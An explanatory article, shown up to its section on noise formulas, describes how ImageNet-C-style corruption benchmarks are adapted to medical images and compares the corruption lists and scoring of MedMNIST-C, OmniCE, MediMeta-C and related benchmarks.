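# ImageNet-C-style corruption benchmarks for medical images

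## What is ImageNet-C, and why adapt it to medical images?

ImageNet-C is a test of how well image classifiers handle degraded images. A classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) described ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation images, which are used to check trained models, degraded them by computer in 15 ways at five strengths, and measured how often classifiers misclassified the results. Since about 2021, researchers have applied the same method to skin lesions, pathology slides, X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and retinal images.

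A corruption is a fixed image-processing operation, such as blur or JPEG compression, that degrades an image without targeting any particular model. A severity level is a numbered strength of a corruption, usually from 1 to 5, defined by specific settings. A corruption benchmark is a labelled test set in which every image appears under a set of corruptions at several severity levels.

### The original recipe

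The 15 corruptions fall into four groups. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption per group, which developers may use to tune a model while keeping the original 15 for testing.

| Group | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
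| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions imitate camera effects. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which consists of scattered bright and dark pixels. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Pixelation occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution picture.

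The 15 corruptions each have five severity levels, so every validation image has 75 degraded versions, ranging from barely different from the original to almost unrecognisable. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity level, so no two images get the same fog pattern. The dataset stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

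The benchmark allows developers to train a model on ImageNet's clean training images and any other data, and to use routine tricks such as cropping and mirroring, or even distortions outside the set of 15. They should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. The benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles degradation it has not met before, which it cannot do if the model was trained on those corruptions.

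Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, showed how much the rule matters. They built a similar benchmark from MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, starting from a pool of 31 corruptions. A network trained on clean digits averaged 90.4% accuracy across the pool. Further training on any single corruption restored nearly full accuracy on that corruption. But when they trained the network on 30 of the corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, so most of the gain came from training on the same corruptions used in the test. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, repeat the rule in a boxed warning for their own medical benchmark.

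The score is called corruption error. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates at the five severity levels and divide the sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an older and weaker network. They then average the results over the 15 corruptions. Dividing adjusts for differences in difficulty. Fog often hides the object while a change in brightness seldom does, so the hard corruptions would otherwise dominate the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the baseline but write that "any baseline will do".

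ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on this scale, where AlexNet scores 100 by definition, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that years of better architectures had improved accuracy but barely changed corruption robustness itself.

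### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and new hospitals

Researchers use the word "robustness" for several different things, and a model can have one kind without the others.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone has searched for in order to make a classifier fail. It is often invisible to the eye. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in terms of averages and worst cases. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct class $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, corruption robustness is

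$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the chance of a right answer on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the lowest that this chance can fall when an opponent picks the worst change $\delta$ within a small budget $b$. In the first formula each corruption should in principle count according to how often it occurs in the world. The ImageNet-C score gives all 15 equal weight, so it is not an estimate of the error rate a model would have in use.

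Doctors have reason to care more about average performance on corrupted images than about adversarial examples. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, a benchmark for brain scans, report that critics have questioned the clinical relevance of adversarial examples because an intelligent system must design the noise, whereas random noise, blur and shifts in contrast occur on their own. Protection against adversarial examples also does not guarantee protection against these ordinary corruptions, or vice versa. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks trained to resist adversarial noise, and their accuracy on the corrupted digits was 79% to 81%, compared with 91% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that adversarial training helps on corrupted versions of small colour photographs, so the relation between the two kinds of protection seems to depend on the images.

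A change of hospital or scanner can alter many things at once. In MRI, according to Boone and colleagues, field strength, scan settings and the design of the pulse sequence (the programmed series of radio pulses that produces the image) affect resolution and the contrast between tissues. They also report that hardware differences affect noise and the evenness of intensity across the image. The patients may differ too. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (2019), a model did well on scans from protocols similar to those in its training data, but substantially worse in clinical cohorts where tissue contrast was visibly different.

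Testing on data from several hospitals is closer to the real situation than any simulation, but when accuracy falls, the test does not show whether contrast, noise, resolution or the mix of patients was responsible. Boone and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier multi-site challenge in heart MRI. A corruption changes one thing by a known amount, which makes the cause of a failure much easier to find but leaves out the combinations that occur in practice. For this or a similar reason, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use both kinds of test in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*. Their "synthetic" shift consists of simulated corruptions of pathology images, and their "natural" shift consists of images from two further medical centres.

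### How medical images differ from photographs

A modality is a kind of medical imaging, and each has its own physics. Chest X-rays and CT both pass X-rays through the body, but CT gives more detail at a higher dose of radiation. Ultrasound uses sound waves, and MRI uses magnetic fields and radio signals. Optical coherence tomography uses light to image the retina at high resolution. Other modalities are closer to ordinary photography. Dermoscopy shows a skin lesion through a magnifying instrument, fundus photography shows the back of the eye, and digital pathology scans a thin slice of stained tissue under a microscope.

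X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images are grayscale maps of a measurement, with no daylight or colour saturation to vary. In some, such as CT, intensity is measured on a scale tied to a physical property of the material. Brightening a photograph imitates stronger sunlight, but adding the same amount to every CT value would imply different tissue. MRI intensities have no such standard scale, and their distribution varies considerably between scanners, so brightness or contrast shifts that would be strange in CT are routine in MRI.

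Diagnosis may also depend on small details in an image. A moderately blurred dog is still easy to tell from a lorry, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, argue that classes in pathology have smaller and less distinct differences, so a classifier relies on details that a corruption can easily damage. They give the example of a cervical cell with a low-grade abnormality. As defocus blur increases, the cell's shape becomes harder to see, and a pathologist would become less sure of the diagnosis. Imam and colleagues found that medical images contain relatively more coarse, slowly varying content than natural images. If both observations are right, classifying medical images depends more on fine detail, even though they contain relatively less of it.

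When ImageNet-C's method is applied to medical images, a severe corruption may hide the disease. The model is then not at fault for an answer scored as wrong.

### Why researchers adapted the recipe

Developers usually report accuracy on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but are not used for training. In medicine, these images tend to be clean. Boone and colleagues note that teams often remove scans with mild artefacts (visible faults of the imaging process) from both training and validation sets, even though clinics sometimes have to use such scans because the patient cannot return for another. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) add in *MedQ-Deg* that degraded images are a particular problem for smaller clinics and poorer regions without advanced equipment. A model can therefore score very well on held-out images without having been tested under the conditions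 that would make it fail.

The clearest early demonstration came from dermatology. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma from nevus, the common mole, and confirmed that the networks matched or beat dermatologists on the usual measures. They then rotated and flipped the test images and altered their brightness and contrast. These changes led to a false positive or a false negative for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test dataset. In one set of 101 lesions from a teledermatology service, the predictions for 16 crossed the decision threshold after at least one change.

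A lesion was counted if any of the changes reversed its prediction, so 22% is not the chance that a single badly lit photograph gets a wrong answer. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, so many of the reversals presumably involved lesions that were already near the threshold. These reversals still matter to patients, because the decision about a biopsy is made at that threshold.

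The finding is more convincing because the networks had already trained on images altered by these same transformations, which should have made the test easy. Real photographs also caused more trouble than the computed changes did. In the same teledermatology collection, 79 lesions had more than one photograph from the same visit, and the network's predictions were inconsistent across photographs for 24 of them (30%).

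Young and colleagues did not build a version of ImageNet-C for skin images. Their tests had no common scale of severity levels, and some of the images are protected health information that they could not release.

There is also evidence from pathology that clean accuracy can mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained a range of networks on cervical cell images and compared each network's error on the clean validation set with its error on images from more than six hospitals absent from training. The correlation was −0.02, so choosing the network with the best validation score was no better than choosing at random. On a second dataset, of tissue that may contain metastatic cancer, the correlation was 0.37. The networks' clean errors on the cervical images ranged only from about 12.6% to 16.1%, which left little variation to correlate, so the result applies more to choosing between similar networks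 than to telling good ones from bad.

Computing corruptions from clean, labelled images avoids the need to collect and label degraded images from real clinics. Each degraded copy inherits the label of the clean original, provided that the diagnosis is still visible. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* notes that labelled clinical data are difficult and expensive to acquire, largely because of strict privacy rules. The labels may also require a biopsy or the agreement of several specialists. Even a large clinical collection would rarely contain the same lesion at five graded strengths of blur.

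Medical imaging adopted this style of testing more slowly than general computer vision, according to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026). Early efforts each covered one modality and used their own scoring method. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) say they built a benchmark across many modalities because of this fragmentation. The older tools are still in use. For example, *MID* (2026) includes an experiment on prostate scans, labelled ROOD-MRI, with ghosting, noise and motion at three severity levels.

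The main benchmarks, by year of publication:

- 2021: SAM-C, corrupted copies of 319 dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi from the Skin Archive Munich, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*.
- 2022: PatchCamelyon-C and LocalTCT-C, nine corruptions of tissue and cervical cell images, by Zhang and colleagues.
- 2023: ROOD-MRI, 11 transformations for testing segmentation (the outlining of structures) in brain MRI; a preprint in March 2022, then *ROOD-MRI* in the journal *NeuroImage*.
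- 2023: OmniCE, 21 corruptions modelled on the preparation and scanning of pathology slides, by Huang and colleagues.
- 2024: MedMNIST-C, 12 datasets from nine modalities, by Di Salvo and colleagues.
- 2025: MediMeta-C, five datasets from five modalities, for models that match images with text, by Imam and colleagues.
- 2026: MedQ-Deg, 24,894 question-and-answer pairs on images from seven modalities, with 18 types of degradation, by Liu and colleagues.

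## Which corruptions are kept, dropped or added for each kind of image?

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the ImageNet-C corruptions for photographs, and some of them, such as snow, don't occur in medical images. Researchers have taken four approaches to this problem. Some run the original suite nearly unchanged, and some apply a short list of generic corruptions to every modality. Di Salvo and colleagues drew up a separate list for each dataset. Huang and colleagues replaced the original suite with corruptions based on the physical causes of bad pathology slides. The resulting lists differ a good deal even for the same modality, and a benchmark score covers only the corruptions on its list.

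### Running the original suite

In *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery*, Wang, Islam and colleagues (2023) tested how well Segment Anything outlines surgical instruments in video frames from robotic operations. Segment Anything is a general-purpose model that outlines an object when the user marks it with a point or a box. The researchers used ImageNet-C's official code, which has 15 test corruptions and four extras, and kept 18 of the 19, including snow, frost and fog.

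They left out only elastic distortion, which stretches and shifts parts of the picture. In classification, the label stays correct after a slight distortion because the picture still shows the same object. In segmentation, the correct answer is a mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the instrument, and if the pixels move, the mask no longer fits. Leaving the corruption out is the simplest solution, but the mask can also be deformed together with the image, as Huang and colleagues do when they simulate folds and cracks in tissue.

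The weather corruptions are hard to defend here. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, frost means ice crystals on a lens or window, which do not form inside a living patient. Fog might pass for smoke from cauterised tissue and spatter for blood on the lens, but Wang and colleagues do not argue this. In uncorrupted frames on which Segment Anything did badly, they name blood, shadows, reflections, motion blur, poor or excessive light, and instruments that hide one another. The suite covers motion blur and, roughly, lighting, but not reflections or overlapping instruments.

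Still, copying ImageNet-C's corruptions makes results easy to compare with those on photographs and leaves researchers less room to pick corruptions that suit their model.

One collection drops only snow, frost and fog and applies the remaining 16 corruptions to every dataset, 12 for testing and four for tuning, according to an August 2024 entry in a copy of the Papers with Code dataset catalogue. This collection is also called MedMNIST-C, but its description does not match the benchmark by Di Salvo and colleagues.

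### One short list for every modality

Imam and colleagues use seven corruptions for all of MediMeta-C: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. They also mention JPEG compression in their description, but their results have no column for it. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) use the same benchmark in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* and list the same seven corruptions, without JPEG. Because they include two kinds of cell image and two kinds of mammogram, they count seven image types, where Imam and colleagues count five datasets.

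Imam and colleagues justify their list of corruptions with reasons close to the original ones for cameras, but they add patient movement as a cause of blur and attribute shifts in brightness and contrast to exposure settings or ambient light. These reasons fit retinal photographs well but mammograms less well, because a mammogram is an X-ray image and room light plays no part in forming it. Zoom blur also has no obvious counterpart in mammography.

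Using the same list of corruptions for every modality makes the modalities comparable. Pixelation, for example, is the same operation on retinal scans and chest X-rays, so its effect on a model can be compared between them. If each modality has its own list, a difference in average scores may only mean that one list is harder.

Imam and colleagues criticize MedMNIST-C for using modality-specific corruptions, for its low resolution, and for ignoring that medical images contain relatively little fine detail. They say their own benchmark reflects clinical variability better. As evidence, they show that corruption changes the balance of coarse and fine content in the images, and that a network's internal features differ between corrupted and clean images. Almost any strong degradation would do both, so this shows that the corruptions have an effect, but not that they resemble clinical faults.

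They also report results on "MedMNIST-C", using the same seven corruptions throughout. Their blood cell results include Gaussian noise and zoom blur, neither of which Di Salvo and colleagues assign to blood cells. MedMNIST-C scores for the same model in two papers can therefore come from different tests.

### MedMNIST-C: a separate list for each dataset

Di Salvo and colleagues used the test images of 12 datasets from MedMNIST+, a collection of medical image datasets in a common format, at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The datasets cover nine modalities: pathology, blood cell microscopy, chest X-ray, abdominal CT, dermoscopy, fundus photography, high-throughput microscopy of tissue, optical coherence tomography (OCT) and breast ultrasound. For each modality, the researchers searched the literature for common faults and chose corruptions to match. They sorted the corruptions into five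 categories: digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific.

The benchmark applies two digital corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, to every dataset. The table shows the rest, but its totals include these two. A plus-minus sign means that the benchmark treats raising and lowering the quantity as two separate corruptions.

| Images | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
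| Pathology, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness ±, contrast ±, saturation | Stain deposit, bubble | 11 |
| Chest X-ray (two datasets), abdominal CT (three datasets) | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Gamma correction ± | 13 |
| Dermoscopy | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Black corner, characters | 15 |
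| Fundus photography | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower brightness, lower contrast | None | 8 |
| Tissue microscopy | Impulse | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | None | 8 |
| OCT | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower contrast | None | 6 |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness ±, lower contrast | None | 7 |

Snow, frost, fog, spatter, frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion are dropped. Brightness, which ImageNet-C groups with the weather corruptions, is kept to represent changes in exposure and illumination.

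JPEG compression and pixelation apply to every kind of image because any image can lose detail when software compresses it or enlarges a small copy. The choice of most other corruptions depends on how the image is made. Speckle noise, a grainy pattern, comes from the scattering of sound waves in ultrasound and from the limited bandwidth of the signal in OCT. It also lowers contrast in OCT, so the benchmark lowers contrast for OCT images but never raises it.

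Di Salvo and colleagues add air bubbles and deposits of undissolved stain to slide images. Pathology and blood cell images share one list of corruptions because their imaging protocols are similar. The list includes no noise, and the researchers do not say why. Sensor noise may be a minor problem for stained slides, which are thin and brightly lit. But Di Salvo and colleagues do add impulse noise to the tissue microscopy dataset, whose microscopes take images at a high rate, so they do not leave noise out of all microscope images.

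Dermoscopy has the longest list of corruptions. Di Salvo and colleagues could draw on SAM-C, an existing corruption benchmark from *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. MedMNIST-C uses noise, blur and lighting corruptions, and adds the dark corners left by the dermatoscope's round field of view and characters that the camera prints over the picture. The list includes no strictly colour corruption, such as a change in saturation, which is surprising for colour images of skin.

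X-ray and CT share a list as well, because both use X-ray radiation. The list includes four kinds of noise mainly because of X-ray images, which Di Salvo and colleagues describe as particularly prone to them. Gamma correction, a brightness adjustment that affects mid-tones more than black or white, imitates a common processing step in both. The CT slices in MedMNIST are ordinary grayscale pictures, so shifting their brightness is more like changing the display settings than changing the measured tissue values. That makes the corruption more reasonable than it would be on raw CT data.

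The benchmark darkens fundus photographs and lowers their contrast, but never brightens them or raises their contrast. Di Salvo and colleagues explain that lighting affects both brightness and contrast, which is a reason to include these corruptions but doesn't justify leaving out overexposure.

The benchmark's documents are inconsistent in a few places. For fundus photographs, the paper's text lists Gaussian and defocus blur, while its table lists defocus and motion blur, as above. The software package by Di Salvo and colleagues contains a registry file with every corruption and its settings, and that file, rather than the paper, is the one to use when reporting results on retinal blur. The paper lists gamma correction as task-specific, but their dataset page puts it in the colour category. This changes the category averages but not a model's overall score.

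The number of corruptions also affects the score. OCT has six and dermoscopy has 15, so JPEG compression and pixelation make up a third of the OCT score and about an eighth of the dermoscopy score. Four of the eight corruptions for tissue microscopy change brightness or contrast, so a model that is sensitive to these changes will score worse on that dataset than on OCT, even if it is equally sensitive on both.

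Di Salvo and colleagues describe the corruptions as specific to each dataset, which mostly means that they chose generic corruptions for each one and set the strengths separately. Only stain deposits, bubbles, black corners and characters imitate a visible object or mark from one kind of imaging, and these apply to three of the 12 datasets. Speckle noise suits ultrasound well, but it is one of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions and also appears in the X-ray and dermoscopy lists. Choosing corruptions for each dataset is still useful because it removes tests that make no sense. But a model can do well on most of MedMNIST-C without being tested on a fault that occurs only in medicine.

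Di Salvo and colleagues have released the corrupted images, which total about 184 GB. The tissue microscopy set was too large to include, so users have to generate it with the code.

### OmniCE: starting from the causes

Huang and colleagues compiled the longest list for one modality by asking what can go wrong at each step in producing a digital pathology image, starting with the removal of the tissue. A technician fixes and dehydrates the tissue, embeds it in wax, cuts a thin section, mounts it on glass, removes the wax and stains it. The usual stains are hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide in pieces, and software joins and compresses them.

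| Step | What goes wrong | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Defective blade | Crack, knife line |
| Cutting | Blade vibrates in its holder | Venetian (fine parallel cracks) |
| Cutting | Loosely attached knife | Thick and thin section (bands of darker and lighter stain) |
| Mounting | Slide not flat | Fold, bubble |
| Staining | Wrong stain concentration or time | Too much or too little hematoxylin, eosin or both (six corruptions) |
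| Staining | Stain not fully dissolved | Stain deposit |
| Staining | Leftover wax, solvent or alkali | Residual wax, residual xylene, residual alkali |
| Scanning | Colour temperature of the lamp | Cold colour, warm colour |
| Scanning | Uneven illumination | Overexposure, underexposure |
| Scanning | Inaccurate focus | Defocus |

Huang and colleagues applied 19 of these 21 corruptions to small image patches from two datasets, one of lymph node tissue and one of colon tissue. Folds and venetian cracks extend over large areas, so they used these two only on a third dataset, of colon tissue sections averaging about 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. Image size thus limits which faults a benchmark can contain, since a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, as in the lymph node data, may lie entirely inside a fold.

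Modeling a corruption on its cause also changes how it affects the image. Of the three leftover substances, wax leaves areas where both stains are uneven, xylene (the solvent that dissolves the wax) disturbs the hematoxylin, and alkali from an earlier washing step disturbs the eosin. A generic change of hue or saturation would affect the whole image, whereas too little hematoxylin fades the nuclei, which pathologists rely on heavily, and leaves the pink tissue around them much as it was. Huang and colleagues reproduce these effects with separate chemical, mechanical and optical simulations.

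The lymph node slides came from different medical centres, so they were adjusted to one staining style before being corrupted. Otherwise, "over-stained" would have meant something different for each centre.

The analysis of causes also has gaps. Huang and colleagues include stitching and compression in the scanning process, but none of their 21 corruptions simulates a stitching error or a compressed file. The list also omits motion blur and the pen marks that pathologists leave on the glass. Working from causes takes a lot of work, too. This list required a detailed study of one laboratory process, and hardly any of it would apply to ultrasound or MRI.

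### Where the lists disagree

Pathology is the best modality for comparison because four groups have made lists of corruptions for it. Zhang and colleagues chose nine in 2022 and gave a cause for each. JPEG compression represents the different formats in which laboratories store slides. Pixelation occurs when a model trained on images at 40x magnification receives images taken at 20x and enlarged to match. Defocus blur comes from imprecise autofocus, and motion blur from movement of the sample during exposure. Brightness, saturation and hue vary with the illumination, the scanner, the stain concentration and the age of the slide. The last two corruptions are pen marks and air bubbles under the cover glass.

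The most recent list is in *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version of Segment Anything trained on degraded medical images. The paper assigns four corruptions to all modalities (Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, contrast and brightness) and adds a few for each. For pathology, it adds colour jitter, a random shift in colour, and ISO noise, which imitates the noise from a camera at high sensitivity.

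| Pathology | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Di Salvo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File handling | JPEG, pixelation | None | JPEG, pixelation | None |
| Noise | None | None | None | Gaussian, ISO |
| Blur | Defocus, motion | Defocus | Defocus, motion | Gaussian |
| Light and colour | Brightness, saturation, hue | Exposure, cold and warm colour | Brightness, contrast, saturation | Brightness, contrast, colour jitter |
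| Uneven or wrong staining | None | Ten corruptions | None | None |
| Objects on the slide | Pen mark, bubble | Stain deposit, bubble | Stain deposit, bubble | None |
| Damaged tissue | None | Crack, knife line, fold, venetian | None | None |

The four lists have only some blur and some change of brightness and colour in common. The three that deal with slides in detail leave out noise, but Li and colleagues include it. Li and colleagues had to cover 35 datasets at once, so the noise probably reflects their decision to apply Gaussian noise everywhere more than a view about slides. Their omission of compression for pathology is harder to explain, because they apply it to endoscopy, fundus photography and dermoscopy, and the storage of large slides was one of the first concerns of Zhang and colleagues.

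Li and colleagues count 12 corruption types, but their assignment table lists 15. The extra three are ISO noise, motion blur and zoom blur, which they assign only to endoscopy, fundus photography and pathology. The six datasets in their main results include none of these modalities, and the breakdown of those results has 12 types, so the count of 12 probably comes from there.

The table below compares the three benchmarks that span many modalities on chest X-rays, fundus photographs and OCT. It covers only noise and blur, where the benchmarks differ most. Poisson noise is another name for shot noise.

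| | Di Salvo and colleagues | Imam and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Gaussian, speckle, impulse and shot noise; Gaussian blur | Gaussian and impulse noise; motion and zoom blur | Gaussian and Poisson noise; Gaussian blur |
| Fundus | Gaussian and speckle noise; defocus and motion blur | Gaussian and impulse noise; motion and zoom blur | Gaussian and ISO noise; Gaussian and zoom blur |
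| OCT | Speckle noise; defocus and motion blur | Gaussian and impulse noise; motion and zoom blur | Gaussian and speckle noise; Gaussian blur |

The OCT row shows that using one list of corruptions for every kind of image can leave out a relevant one. Speckle is the only kind of noise with a clear physical cause in OCT, and both Di Salvo and colleagues and Li and colleagues include it. MediMeta-C does not, so a model could be very sensitive to speckle and still score well on its OCT images. For chest X-rays, MedMNIST-C and MediMeta-C have no type of blur in common, and only MediMeta-C tests for the effect of patients moving and breathing during an exposure.

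The two groups also differ on CT, ultrasound and dermoscopy. For CT, Di Salvo and colleagues use the X-ray list, which has no motion corruption, while Li and colleagues add a step-wise motion artifact, as they do for MRI. For ultrasound, both groups include speckle, but Li and colleagues add salt-and-pepper noise (another name for impulse noise) and Di Salvo and colleagues add motion blur. For dermoscopy, Li and colleagues vary the colour and leave out black corners and characters.

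The benchmarks also cover imaging types unevenly. MedMNIST-C, the broadest classification benchmark, has no MRI or mammography. Its breast images are ultrasound scans, while those in MediMeta-C are mammograms, but Imam and colleagues group both under "breast imaging". The list by Li and colleagues does include MRI, with Rician and Rayleigh noise, whose statistics follow from how a scanner turns its radio signal into an image.

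The choice between Gaussian and defocus blur matters less than some other disagreements, because both soften an image and a model that handles one will probably handle the other fairly well. The choice between speckle and impulse noise matters more, because they look quite different. Leaving out tissue folds also matters more, because testing a model on generic blurs would not reveal a weakness to them.

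### Faults that no filter on a finished image can produce

Nearly all of these corruptions alter the pixels of a finished image, but many clinical faults arise before the image is formed. A metal hip implant blocks X-rays, so some of the measurements behind a CT slice are wrong, and the reconstruction spreads the errors across the slice as bright and dark streaks. Their pattern depends on the shape of the metal and the path of each ray, so a realistic simulation has to work from the original measurements or recreate them. None of the lists above includes metal artifacts.

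Positioning errors are also hard to simulate. If a patient stands slightly turned for a chest X-ray, the heart, ribs and lungs overlap differently, and a flat image doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the new overlap. Cropping can imitate an X-ray that cuts off the bottom of the lungs. But if the disease was in the missing part, the original label is no longer right, and the benchmark loses its main advantage over newly collected images, which is that it can reuse existing labels.

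Even simple geometric changes are mostly absent from these benchmarks. MedMNIST-C has neither rotation nor flipping, although both altered melanoma predictions in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*. These changes are easy to compute, and they are realistic because a dermatologist can hold the instrument at any angle. Mu and Gilmer's benchmark of handwritten digits does include rotation, shearing, scaling and shifting.

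A benchmark that presents single images cannot test for failures that involve the whole examination. For example, a mammography examination normally includes two views of each breast, which radiologists compare, and a system that expects both may fail if one is missing or mislabelled. Missing slices in a CT series may cause similar failures.

All of these benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, though an image can have several faults at once. Testing combinations would be a lot of work. The 15 corruptions for dermoscopy at five severity levels give 75 versions of each image, and every pair at every combination of levels would add 2,625 more. Di Salvo and colleagues mention multiple corruptions only as a possible extension of their training method.

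But faults often have a common cause and occur together. Speckle lowers contrast in OCT, as Di Salvo and colleagues point out, but their benchmark treats speckle and low contrast as separate corruptions. A badly mounted blade could easily leave both knife lines and uneven thickness in the same section. A model might handle each fault alone but fail on both together, and none of these benchmarks would detect that. Testing a few pairs with a known common cause would be feasible, and more informative than testing all 2,625.

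### Is the literature a good enough guide?

Di Salvo and colleagues chose their corruptions from published work. This is a sensible way to cover nine modalities because every choice has some support and nobody needs to be an expert in all of OCT, ultrasound and slide preparation.

But the literature Di Salvo and colleagues used includes earlier corruption benchmarks. For pathology they cite Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, and for dermoscopy the Skin Archive Munich benchmark. Those benchmarks also adapted ImageNet-C, so part of the justification for including a generic corruption is that an earlier benchmark had included it. This favors faults that are easy to compute. For instance, Di Salvo and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' OmniCE but took over none of its ten staining errors or four kinds of tissue damage. They may have had practical reasons, since Huang and colleagues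 had only promised to release their code and detailed settings after publication.

Model behaviour can also guide the choice. Mu and Gilmer used the results of their training experiments, together with principles such as breadth, to pick 15 corruptions from their pool of 31. This helps to avoid including several corruptions that test the same weakness, but it does not make the list realistic. Their final set includes zigzag lines drawn across the digit and a filter that reduces the digit to its edges.

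A more direct method would be to take a few thousand consecutive examinations from a hospital, including those that staff rejected, and count the faults. None of the medical benchmarks above reports such a count. The literature can establish that bubbles occur on slides, but benchmark designers also need to know whether they occur on one slide in ten or one in a thousand, because the benchmark's average gives bubbles the same weight as poor focus. Counting would also reveal common faults that nobody has written about because they are uninteresting.

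Zhang and colleagues write that their simulated corruptions are not equivalent to real ones, though they think performance on them still reflects how well a model adapts. Li and colleagues say their method needs testing on real patient motion and on the noise of particular machines. Imam and colleagues call for more corruption types and real clinical data.

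## How is each corruption computed?

Most corruptions are short formulas that change each pixel, or each small group of neighbouring pixels, in a finished image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts such degradations by the stage where the fault arises: the environment in front of the camera, the sensor and optics, image processing and storage, or transfer between devices. It also sorts them by visible effect, because faults with different causes can look alike. Poor focus, movement and smoothing by software all look like blur, but a model that handles one may still fail on another.

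Becker and colleagues designed the scheme for photographs, where the environment mostly means weather. For a pathology slide, the nearest equivalent is tissue preparation. The medical lists contain no transfer faults, such as memory errors, so the other three stages cover every corruption in those lists.

In the formulas below, $x$ is a pixel's stored 8-bit value divided by 255, so it ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x'$ is the corrupted value. The software sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, which is called clipping, and then rounds all results to the nearest of the 256 storable levels.

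### Sensor: noise

The types of noise differ mainly in how their strength depends on pixel brightness. The table compares a dark pixel of value 0.20 with a bright pixel of value 0.80. The spread is the standard deviation of the corrupted value before clipping. $n$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Noise | Formula | Spread at 0.20 | Spread at 0.80 |
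|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.08$ | $x' = x+\sigma n$ | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Speckle, $\sigma=0.08$ | $x' = x+\sigma x n$ | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Shot, $c=60$ | $x' = \mathrm{Poisson}(cx)/c$ | 0.058 | 0.115 |
| Impulse, $p=0.03$ | $x' = 0$ or $1$, each with probability $p/2$; otherwise $x$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rician, $\sigma=0.08$ | $x' = \sqrt{(x+\sigma n_1)^2+(\sigma n_2)^2}$ | 0.076 | 0.080 |

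Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere, so it matters most in dark areas. A standard deviation of 0.08 is 40% of a dark pixel's value of 0.2 but only 10% of a bright pixel's value of 0.8. Speckle noise is proportional to brightness, so it leaves a black pixel black. In an ultrasound image, a fluid-filled cyst is nearly black, so it stays clean under speckle but turns grainy under Gaussian noise.

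Shot noise simulates random variation in the number of photons a sensor counts. For a pixel of value $x$, the software draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$, then divides by $c$ to return to the original scale. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{cx}/c = \sqrt{x/c}$. With $c = 60$, the mean count is 12 photons for the dark pixel ($x = 0.2$) and 48 for the bright one ($x = 0.8$), so the standard deviations are 0.058 and 0.115.

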